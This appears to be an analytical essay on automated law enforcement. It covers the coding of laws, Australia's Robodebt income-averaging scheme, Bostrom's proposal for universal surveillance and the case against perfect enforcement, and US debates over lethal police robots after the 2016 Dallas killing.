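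A program gives every driver with the same readings the same result. If it contains an unfair rule, anyone who can read the code can find the rule and change it, which is much harder to do with the habits of a thousand officers. Shay and her colleagues accepted that coded enforcement is unbiased in its execution, but said that the bias of whoever wrote the code is built in.

There is also good evidence that code can apply a complicated law accurately. French researchers rebuilt the country's income tax calculation in a system named Mlang and ran it on the tax administration's private tests, which lawyers had written. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that the system passed all 476 usable cases for 2018.

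Income tax is a favourable case, though, because much of it is arithmetic and the results can be checked against an official answer. Rules of conduct are often vaguer. German traffic law, for example, requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance". Engineers coding this rule for self-driving cars worked with legal experts and used court decisions and a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, so a car at 100 km/h should stay 50 metres behind the next. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), which describes this work, also mentions a system that allows 5% over the speed limit to match how police enforce it.

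Discretion can survive automation as a tolerance that somebody has chosen openly. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system that calls balls and strikes, also found a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the way the technology enforces it. However, a tolerance that covers a driver going 3 mph over the limit doesn't help one going 20 mph over because her passenger is having a heart attack, whom an officer could excuse.

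### Can anyone check the code?

If programmers are making legal decisions, the obvious remedy is to have lawyers check them. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language designed so that lawyers can compare the code with the statute. Its designers gave French lawyers a two-hour course and asked whether they could certify that a piece of code matched the law exactly. Seven said they could, but only two of those seven spotted a bug that the designers had planted in the code.

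The designers call this very encouraging, which is reasonable given that the lawyers were new to the language and were reading American tax law. But it is a weak safeguard, because five of the seven lawyers willing to certify the code missed the mistake, and a government could have pointed to their approval.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules* describes an Australian study in which legally trained people turned parts of the Copyright Act into code. Their versions differed unless they first agreed on what the key terms meant. The result resembles that of the speeding experiment, but here a lack of legal training can't explain the differences.

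A written specification may itself be faulty. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of ambiguities in Italy's electoral law, describes a case involving vote-counting software in New South Wales, Australia. Under the state's system, votes can pass from one candidate to another, and the law was unclear about which transfer counted as the last when several candidates won seats at once. The official specification contained a prose description and an outline of the program, which contradicted each other. The software followed the defective version, was certified despite the error, and changed the result of a council election.

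Testing the program's output against independent answers seems more reliable than reading the code. When Catala's designers coded French family benefits, their results matched the official simulator and showed that another program, OpenFisca, had left out a rule. When nobody knows the right answer, testers can check whether the program's answers relate to each other as they should. TENFORTY tests tax software this way. For example, a tester who doesn't know what a family owes can still check that an extra deductible expense doesn't increase it.

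Language models could take over some of the programmers' work. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* lists several recent tests, including one from 2026 in which models turned American tax provisions into formal rules and another in which they took the certification test for volunteers who help people with their tax returns. LawShift alters the text of statutes and tests how well models then predict judgments, which should reveal whether a model is relying on its memory of the old law. These tests are useful for measuring accuracy, but inaccuracy was only part of the problem with the speeding programs. If the statute doesn't say whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty, a model has to choose, as the students did, and it has no more authority to do so than they had.

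For this reason Shay and her colleagues warned against leaving the coding of laws to outside contractors. They wanted someone with rule-making authority to make the coding decisions, a body to set standards for automated enforcement, and code that anyone could examine. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, has promoted a related idea called Rules as Code, in which governments publish an official machine-readable version of a rule alongside the text. That would at least let a legislature decide whether the code issues one ticket or sixty.

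### The arithmetic of Robodebt

Robodebt's most important coding choice was how to convert annual income into fortnightly income. Australia pays many benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office had figures for the year. To find people it had overpaid, the Department of Human Services compared the two. Where it had no better information, its system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

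In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and goes on benefits for the other half. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200. While on benefits she earns nothing, truthfully reports this and correctly receives $600.

- Annual income: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
- Averaged income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
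- Benefit at that income: $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200
- Supposed overpayment: $600 − $200 = $400 a fortnight
- Supposed debt: 13 × $400 = $5,200

She owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of $5,200. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, reported it and received $200, averaging would have given the right answer. The method therefore works for people with regular wages but fails for those whose income varies, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of the year.

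Students were especially exposed to errors from averaging. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the expert whom the later official inquiry asked to study averaging explains that the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June, doesn't coincide with the academic year. A student who lived on benefits until finishing a degree in November and started a full-time job in January would receive both benefits and a salary in the same tax year, and averaging would spread the salary back over the months of study.

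The kind of test that TENFORTY uses on tax software would have exposed the mistake without anyone needing to know what any person owed. The test could move $2,000 of the worker's wages from a fortnight when she had a job to one when she was on benefits, with nothing else changed. If she didn't report the money, she would actually have been overpaid, so her debt should change. But the averaged debt would still be $5,200, because her annual total is the same.

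Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* notes that the scheme used no advanced technology and that even using algorithms to find overpayments wasn't new. The scheme treated everyone with the same annual income and the same benefits alike, which is the consistency that supporters of automated rules ask for, but it was consistently wrong about many of them.

### Who had to prove what

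A mismatch between tax and benefit records is a sensible reason to ask questions. Before Robodebt, department staff examined mismatches and could obtain pay records from an employer before deciding whether there was a debt. Robodebt removed most of this work. The department asked the person to explain the mismatch, and if they didn't reply or couldn't produce evidence, the system used their average income.

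This reversed the burden of proof, so that people had to show they didn't owe money, where previously the department had to show that they did. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Someone who received a letter in 2016 might therefore have needed payslips from five years earlier, from a bar that had since closed.

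Shifting the burden of proof onto welfare recipients mattered more than the bad arithmetic. If staff had still needed evidence from an employer before raising a debt, averaging would have produced a list of people to investigate, and the investigations would have cleared the many who were innocent. Without that step, any gap in someone's paperwork could become a debt.

Hartzog and colleagues argued in 2015 that when a government automates one part of enforcement, it should deliberately keep or add human involvement in another. Slowness protects people, because an agency that needs an hour of staff time for each case will drop the weak ones. Robodebt instead made accusations easy to make and removed the human check. The work of checking moved to the people accused, who often had little money and no training in the benefit rules.

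American agencies had made similar mistakes earlier. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes benefit systems that programmers had given the wrong rules, mostly through error or inattention. The systems cut off people's benefits without explanation, and many kept no record that would let anyone work out why. People can't appeal effectively if they can't find out what they are appealing against. Surden looked at automatic copyright enforcement on YouTube, where programs often remove legal videos, and suggested that appealing should be as easy as the removal was. By that standard, an agency that needs only a database match to claim a debt shouldn't demand five-year-old payslips from the person who disputes it.

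### The warnings

In the speeding experiment, nobody had a reason to defend a bad program, and the students disliked their own. The officials and ministers behind Robodebt kept it running for about four years. It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued to raise debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

The government had many chances to stop the scheme. Officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether it was legal, according to evidence reported by The New Daily (2023). In numerous cases, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected the use of averaging and ruled for the people who had appealed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite these rulings and several inquiries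 by oversight bodies. The official report later criticised some of those bodies, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

The tribunal cases show a limit of appeals. A police officer whose ticket is overturned in court may be more careful next time. But when the tribunal cancelled an averaged debt, only the person who had appealed was freed from it, and the same calculation kept producing debts for everyone else. Most of them would never appeal, and some probably assumed that the government's computer was right. Appeals can correct an automated system only if someone is obliged to change the code, or stop using it, when the same ground of appeal keeps succeeding.

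The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then, according to Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless*, it had raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, or about $4,000 each. The New Daily reports that the government actually took more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Debt collectors pursued some of them. Mothers told the official inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

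Better programming wouldn't have prevented these harms, because the software carried out an unlawful policy as its designers intended. The error was in the legal and factual claim that an average could prove a debt, and the people in charge had been told about it. Still, automation made the policy possible on this scale. If officials had needed to sign each of the 433,000 debts, some would presumably have asked for evidence or refused.

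### Who answered for it

A class action ended in 2020 with a settlement of $1.2 billion, and the government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. In her July 2023 report, Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She wrote that it had traumatised people on the off-chance they owed money. Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who was social services minister when the scheme began, testified that he was told averaging was an established practice. The commission rejected this as untrue, according to the Goulburn Post.

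Holmes used a sealed section to name the people she was referring for possible criminal or civil action. She referred six of them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate. In a statement reproduced in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, it explained that the royal commission had already fully explored their conduct and that an investigation was unlikely to produce significant new evidence. It also said that it could not impose a sanction or give victims a remedy.

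The anti-corruption commission later reopened the matter, heard 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report in March 2026. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, a hostile commentary that may not summarise the report fairly, complains that the report's scenarios all but exonerated Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department until 2017. More than six years after the court ruling, Australians were still arguing about who was responsible. Responsibility for a police shooting usually begins with the officer who fired, but in Robodebt ministers, senior officials, lawyers and programmers all contributed to how debts were decided, and none of them decided any particular debtor's case.

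The royal commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. No such body existed when IDM reported in 2024. On 5 November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent Australian research organisation, warned in its report *Computer Says No* that the government risked repeating the scandal. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes the Centre's main example, a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need. The staff who carry out the assessments have the information to see the mistake but aren't allowed to correct it, so their involvement doesn't amount to human control.

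In September 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain its basis, and guarantee a right to review. It was still before the House of Representatives in November. These duties would have helped the worker with the false $5,200 debt, because reading "we divided your annual income by 26" in a letter would have shown her what was wrong. They might not have stopped the scheme, which continued even though people found out about averaging, sought review and won. The Centre for Public Integrity also wants compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent body that can investigate them. If that body could also order an agency to switch a system off, it would provide what Australia lacked between 2016 and 2019.

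## A monitor worn by everyone: Bostrom's proposal and the case against perfect enforcement

The Australians wrongly charged by Robodebt could still complain to journalists, sue the government and vote against it. A more powerful system might leave people less able to do these things. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a device that everyone on Earth would wear so that police could stop anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. He examines what this would require and what it might prevent, but doesn't simply recommend it. By then, legal scholars had been arguing for a decade that perfect enforcement is undesirable even when the government means well.

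### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the imagined history, governments could close every physics department, but somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. They could confiscate glass and batteries but would never find them all. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would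 destroy many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

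Threats of punishment won't stop someone who is willing to die. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people would use a new weapon, and nobody knows how many users it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose also that the number needed is equally likely to lie in any of the five tenfold ranges between 1 and 100,000. Halving the group to 50,000 helps only if the number needed is between 50,000 and 100,000. That covers 0.3 of one range (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30) out of five, so the risk falls by 6%.

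The remaining option is to catch people while they prepare. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Every state would have to take part, because a state that refused could shelter plotters. He therefore wants very effective preventive policing within states and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

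### How the device would work

Bostrom calls his scheme the High-tech Panopticon, after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. (He chose the Orwellian name deliberately.) People may take it off only where other sensors are watching, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
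2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
3. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station that is open day and night.
4. A "freedom officer" watches and listens, and can speak to the wearer to ask for an explanation or a better view.
5. The officer can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone to investigate.
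6. If the wearer keeps going after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest or the authorities may impose another penalty.

An officer decides whether to intervene, so the system isn't autonomous. Whether the officer's decision amounts to human control depends on how much time the officer has for each alarm, which depends on the budget.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world GDP. That percentage seems to rely on GDP adjusted for local prices, because at 2019 market exchange rates, $140 for each of 7.7 billion people comes to about 1.2%. Bostrom expects the system to pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would save money on police, courts and prisons.

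That budget allows for few false alarms. If each wearer set off one a week, and an officer who costs $20 an hour spent five minutes on it, the officers' time would come to 260 minutes a year per wearer and cost about $87, well over half the $140. With one false alarm a day, it would cost about $608. Either the software would have to be very good at ignoring innocent behaviour, such as handling knives, fertiliser and bleach, or the officers would have only seconds to judge each case.

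Bostrom expects that a public frightened by the loss of a few great cities would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He suggests in a note that tags could replace prison in such a crisis, and that only people on a list of suspects would have to wear one.

### Safeguards and dangers

The software would blur intimate body parts, and it could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Machines and people would both monitor the officers. Bostrom also proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must give permission before the system can operate and each decision-maker sees only the information they need. In a note, he describes a possible version in which the software sends an anonymous clip to 100 random citizens, and the police receive it only if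 at least ten vote to investigate. This idea deserves more than a note, because people whom no government had chosen would decide whether an alarm reached the police.

Bostrom concedes that the system would carry serious dangers. A despot could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. People who felt they were always being recorded might stop saying anything provocative. Even a well-run system could have design flaws that appear only after years of use, or could inspire other governments to build one without the safeguards.

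Waiting until a black ball appears would avoid these dangers for now, but there might be only days or hours of warning, and the system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building it early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create a tool for "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. It might, but a government that later panicked would also have a finished system to switch on.

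Bostrom concludes only that there is a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He later told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". This is accurate, although he says almost nothing in the paper about how to weigh the dangers. He ends it by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection.

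### How a government could make itself impossible to remove

The worst danger of the panopticon is that whoever controls it might change its purpose and then use it to stop anyone from restoring the original purpose. The argument for this claim has five premises.

1. Whoever controls the tags can change what the software looks for.
2. Sooner or later, someone in control will want to use them against opponents.
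3. Opponents can't restore the old rules without meeting, planning and persuading others.
4. Tags that reveal preparations for an attack also reveal preparations for a protest or a strike.
5. The government needs only a few people's cooperation to act on what the tags reveal.

If all five are true, one bad government could last indefinitely.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2008) describes devices that their makers can still alter after selling them. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in millions of boxes already in customers' homes because it infringed a patent, though the order was on hold when Zittrain wrote. The FBI has also had a carmaker secretly turn on the microphones in a navigation system to listen to the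 car's occupants. Structured transparency would make such changes harder if several bodies had to agree to them. But if one government appoints the heads of all those bodies, requiring their separate consent adds little protection.

The second premise depends on how long the system lasts. If the risk of a hostile takeover were, hypothetically, 1% a year, the cumulative risk would be about 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century. Bostrom's argument also relies on accumulating risk, because the longer a civilisation keeps inventing technologies, the more likely it is to invent one that destroys it. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should also take a small annual risk of takeover seriously.

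The third premise is doubtful in a working democracy, where voters can remove a government without forming a secret organisation. But a camera worn around the neck would film the voter's ballot paper. Bostrom notes that the authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because they could see everything people typed and read. A legislature could exempt polling booths, lawyers' offices and newsrooms from monitoring. Exempting polling booths would be fairly safe, but plotters could use an unmonitored office.

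The fourth premise seems right. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. That restricts what officials may do with the video, but the cameras would still record everything. Software might even recognise a demonstration more easily than a new weapon, since it could be trained on thousands of earlier demonstrations.

East Germany's history gives some reason to doubt the fifth premise. Its secret police had about 90,000 employees and many more informants, yet the government fell in 1989, after security forces held back from attacking a huge crowd in Leipzig. Zittrain observes that mass control has traditionally needed many people, some of whom refuse, delay or leak. The panopticon would also need many officers, but they would wear tags too. If machines replaced them, the premise would be much harder to reject. Bostrom considers such an AI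 police force in a note and worries that it could free a ruler from the fear of revolt, though he adds that a ruler this secure would also have less reason to kill anyone.

Zittrain expected that if one state erased a text everywhere within its borders, copies would survive in states that hadn't banned it. Bostrom's scheme weakens this protection because it has to include every state. He compares a country that refused to join, perhaps out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates.

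The risk that the system would keep a bad government in power is hard to remove through better design, because the universal coverage and early interception that make the system effective against plotters would make it just as effective against citizens trying to repeal it. Such a government would not necessarily last for ever, since rulers die and their allies fall out.

### Perfect enforcement by a well-meaning government

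Most of Zittrain's objections apply even when the government isn't tyrannical. He wrote about software and copyright, but his reasons apply to other rules. One is that strict enforcement also enforces the regulator's mistakes. The US government once sponsored a service to help Iranians get around their government's internet censorship. To stop them from using it for pornography, the service blocked every site with "ass" in its address, including usembassy.state.gov.

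Some mistakes take decades to recognise. Censors once banned *Candide* and *Ulysses*, but copies still existed when later officials lifted the bans. If the censors had been able to delete every copy, lifting the bans would not have brought the books back.

People entitled to object to a breach sometimes prefer to allow it. A television company may leave illegal clips online while it works out whether they are good publicity. Film studios opposed video recorders and later earned large sums from video rentals. A machine that blocked every breach would take this choice away from the people it was protecting.

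Legislators and judges have also relied on enforcement being expensive. *The Changing Cost of Surveillance* (2014), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes an estimate that following a suspect by GPS is 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to do it. When police had to use officers, they could follow only people they seriously suspected, so a rule allowing them to follow anyone did limited harm. The researchers behind the estimate propose that courts find a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy when a new technique costs less than a tenth as much as the old one. The threshold is arbitrary, but it would make courts reconsider a rule when the cost that used to limit its use has fallen that far.

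Severe penalties may rest on a similar assumption. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, who distinguishes rules for how the public should behave from rules for how judges should treat offenders. A law can set a harsh penalty to deter people, while judges quietly show mercy to someone who acted under duress. That mercy would disappear if machines applied the published penalty every time, and if programmers wrote it into the code, people would learn which excuses worked.

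Zittrain is less worried about traffic-light cameras, because they begin a case that the driver can contest. He also accepts that murder would be a good candidate for prevention by design, if that were possible.

### The value of being able to disobey

In 1955 Claudette Colvin, who was fifteen, refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and Rosa Parks did the same nine months later. Police arrested them both. Colvin became one of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit that ended segregation on the city's buses the following year. The United States repealed its ban on alcohol in 1933, after millions of people had ignored it.

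Colvin broke the rule openly and accepted arrest, so perfect detection would not have defeated her. Perfect prevention, such as a bus that could physically keep her out of the seat, would have left the police nothing to arrest her for. In the case of laws against sex between men, detection alone would have been enough to destroy the community that later campaigned for repeal. Many men broke those laws in private for generations, and the community could form because the police didn't know about most of them.

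Disobedience doesn't always help justice, though. White officials in the American South defied court orders to integrate schools, and stricter enforcement would have helped Black children. So the historical argument can't show that disobedience is good on average. It is still strong because a society that can't tell which of its laws are unjust needs some way to find out, and people who break a law and defend their reasons provide one.

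The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for designing places and products so that people can't break a rule. People can decide whether to respect a "no entry" sign, but a locked gate removes that choice. Brownsword worries that if machines remove most such choices, people will have fewer chances to do the right thing because it is right. Zittrain similarly argues that in a completely controlled environment, nobody can tell whether good behaviour reflects a person's character.

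This argument is weak against any single lock. A bank vault doesn't make anyone a worse person, and people would still face many moral choices that no law covers, such as whether to visit a lonely relative. The argument is stronger against a device that follows people everywhere and speaks to them whenever they seem about to break a rule, because someone who grew up with one might never learn to behave well without it.

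The German legal scholar Timo Rademacher has asked whether the constitution should recognise a "right to violate the law". Critics of surveillance usually say that it inhibits lawful behaviour or affects too many innocent people. Rademacher thinks courts will need a new argument because better AI is weakening these objections. Both would lose force if software became accurate enough to disturb only offenders. Germany's Constitutional Court already used a different argument in a December 2018 ruling on licence-plate scanning, reasoning that members of a free community shouldn't constantly have to account for their own righteousness.

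The right is less alarming than its name suggests, because a person could have the right to remain physically able to break a rule and still be punished for doing so. German law protected something similar when it first allowed highly automated driving, by requiring that the driver be able to override or switch off the system at any time. A driver who overrides the system to break the speed limit can still be fined, but one who is racing to a hospital can argue that speeding was necessary.

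### Victims, unequal enforcement and lower penalties

A right to break the law belongs to the offender, but using it may harm someone else. A woman whose violent former husband ignores a court order has little reason to value his freedom to choose. States also have a duty to protect people, and a government that could have prevented her murder but chose not to would owe her family a strong justification. This is the best reply to the case against perfect enforcement, and Zittrain largely accepts it for murder. But it justifies prevention only where a breach seriously harms someone, which leaves out most traffic, drug and copyright offences. It also assumes that the machine can recognise the offence, which Sheckley's watchbirds could not do.

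Selective enforcement is often discriminatory as well. According to a comment from Stanford CIS (2010), a Stanford University research centre on internet law, the legal scholars Neal Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng favour enforcing rules through design because it is less discriminatory or more effective. A speed bump, for example, slows every driver alike. Zittrain agrees that traffic-light cameras may be fairer than officers, since a driver can't get special treatment for being rich or white.

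This reply is persuasive when the authorities punish everyone they catch. But the panopticon might record far more offences than prosecutors could handle, so prosecutors would still have to choose whom to charge, and they could find an offence to charge almost anyone with. Limiting the tags to a list of suspects would also bring back discrimination, since officials would decide who goes on the list.

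Bostrom points out that lower penalties would answer part of the complaint about harshness. Suppose the fine for speeding is $500 and the police catch one offence in 50. Each offence then costs the driver $10 on average. If cameras caught every offence, a $10 fine would be an equal deterrent to a driver who thinks only about averages. Someone who sped a hundred times would pay about $1,000 under either system. If the legislature installed the cameras but kept the fine at $500, the same driver would owe $50,000.

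So legislators should have to review the penalty before anyone automates a rule. Some may resist, because keeping the higher fine raises more money. And a lower penalty doesn't help people like Colvin if the machine prevents the act.

### Is the danger great enough?

How much this matters to Bostrom's argument depends on how likely a black ball is. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that Bostrom doesn't claim the world is vulnerable. Hanson says many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or any other threat. He also cites the lawyers' warning that extreme cases make bad law.

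Missing data are a good reason to distrust claims about a trend, but they are a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, because his black ball could be a single discovery. Nobody could have used pre-1933 records of deaths from explosives to predict whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make. Bostrom also accepts that the case for surveillance is only as strong as his hypothesis is probable, and he gives no figure for that probability. Without one, nobody can say whether the protection would be worth the risk of permanent tyranny.

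*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue. Bostrom had partly answered the first objection by pointing out that a weapon that let one person destroy a city would be disastrous even if only one person in a million used it. But his answer assumes that the weapon needs almost no skill, money or help. If it needed a team, any member might reveal the plan. Surveillance could also increase the danger by radicalising some of the people it watches.

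In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critic, Maxwell Tabarrok, accused Bostrom of offering a one-size-fits-all antidote. A commenter replied that Bostrom does discuss the disadvantages. Tabarrok conceded that his wording was sloppy but pointed out that he had described the case as *pro tanto* elsewhere in the essay.

The objection about technological development is stronger, because governments can slow or control particular technologies without stopping science. Bostrom thinks giving up technology in general is infeasible, but he supports slowing the dangerous parts and speeding up protective ones. His examples are much less intrusive than the tags. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Laboratories that handle dangerous material could check their staff's backgrounds, and suppliers could verify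 their customers' identities.

Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time. They would not stop someone from making a bomb out of glass and metal. But they require monitoring a few thousand workplaces instead of eight billion people, and voters who came to dislike them could still organise without wearing a camera. If a discovery ever made mass killing possible with ordinary household objects, the case for the tags would be far stronger. No one has yet made such a discovery, and Bostrom's case for building the system in advance depends on accepting a known danger of tyranny as insurance against one.

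## Police robots in the United States, from Dallas to the bills of 2026

Nobody has built Bostrom's monitoring system, but American police already own many machines that they could arm. About 1,500 US police agencies fly drones, according to a Los Angeles Police Department figure in Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*. Many also have bomb-disposal robots. Police have killed someone with a robot only once, in Dallas in July 2016, using a weapon they improvised that night. Legislators, police and manufacturers have argued since then about whether anyone should be allowed to do it again.

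### The Dallas killing

On the evening of 7 July 2016, a crowd marched through central Dallas to protest against police killings of Black men in Louisiana and Minnesota. As the march was ending, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old army veteran, opened fire on the officers guarding it. He killed five and wounded several more, then retreated into a college building and shot at officers who came near.

Negotiators talked to Johnson for about two hours. According to the police chief, David Brown, Johnson laughed, sang, asked how many officers he had killed and said he wanted to kill more. He also claimed to have planted bombs in the area, though police later found none. Brown asked his tactical team for a plan that wouldn't expose more officers to gunfire. He later said they took 15 or 20 minutes to come up with one, which was to put about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, on the arm of a bomb-disposal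 robot. Brown approved the plan. In the early hours of 8 July, officers drove the robot close to Johnson by remote control and set off the charge, which killed him.

People were in control of the robot that killed Johnson. Police operated it remotely, and a named person with the authority to stop the operation had time to consider it. Objections to what happened in Dallas therefore have to be about whether police should use such a weapon at all, or about who should set the rules for it beforehand.

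Brown said afterwards that he would do it again. In January 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to indict the officers involved. A grand jury decides only whether there is enough evidence for a criminal charge, so its decision set no precedent on when police may kill with a robot.

### The constitutional test

The US test for police use of force comes from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer at the scene. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. They must also allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good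 reason to believe that he threatens death or serious injury, and they are expected to give a warning where feasible.

A robot has no life to defend, which removes the most common reason for a police shooting. Suppose a man alone in a house points a rifle at a police officer coming through the door. The officer is allowed to shoot him. If police send in a robot instead, with its operator two streets away, the man threatens only equipment. Destroying it could be a crime, but police are not allowed to kill someone to protect property. The operator would need another reason to shoot, such as a hostage in the room or neighbours within range of the rifle.

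The allowance for split-second decisions is also much weaker, because an operator who is in no danger can usually wait, look again or speak to the person through the robot. Isaacs and colleagues call it an "intriguing possibility" to extend the laws on officers' conduct to police robots. That would work for the first and third *Graham* questions, but a court would have to consider the second without counting danger to the machine.

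Without the robot, officers in Dallas would have had to go in and face real danger. Johnson had killed five people, was still armed and had said he would kill more, so a court would probably have found it reasonable for police to kill him. The best counterargument is that he was cornered, and that police could have waited longer or sent in tear gas. American courts give this argument limited weight because they generally don't require officers to choose the least harmful option. It would carry more weight under the necessity rule in the UN's Basic Principles.

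A more recent ruling may make courts stricter about police robots. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), a case about an officer who jumped onto a moving car and shot the driver, the Supreme Court held that judges must consider everything that led up to the use of force. Some lower courts, including the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had looked only at the moment of danger. A judge would now have to consider that a department had hours to plan and chose to load the robot with explosives instead of gas.

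Even a person whom police had clearly wronged might recover no damages. Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, an officer usually has to pay only if earlier cases had made it clear that the conduct was unlawful, and almost no earlier cases involve robots. Lawyers could rely on cases about guns, since killing someone who threatens nobody is unlawful whatever the weapon, but less obvious abuses would be harder to challenge.

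### San Francisco approves lethal robots, then bans them

A California law that took effect in 2022 requires police to have a written policy for their military-style equipment, including remote-controlled ground vehicles. The city council, or its equivalent, must approve the policy at a public meeting. San Francisco's police had 17 robots, 12 of them working and none armed, but the law still required the department to write down how it might use them.

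Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the draft banning the use of robots as force against any person. The police struck it out. Their version allowed robots during arrests, when serving warrants and in emergencies, among other situations. It allowed lethal use when members of the public or officers faced an imminent risk of death that outweighed "any other force option". This wording is confused, because a risk can't outweigh an option. Presumably the police meant that no other option would be good enough, but they didn't specify who decides this or how thoroughly that person must consider the alternatives.

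On 29 November 2022 the board approved an amended version by eight votes to three. Officers now had to try other kinds of force or de-escalation first, or conclude that these wouldn't work. Only the chief, an assistant chief or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise lethal use. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use explosives, as in Dallas. The decision attracted worldwide attention. Har and Lauer (2022) reported it for the Associated Press in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*.

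San Francisco ordinances need two votes, and the second is usually a formality. After a week of protests, the supervisors used the second vote on 6 December to ban lethal use of police robots and sent the question back to a committee. Police in Oakland, across the bay, had already dropped a similar request in October.

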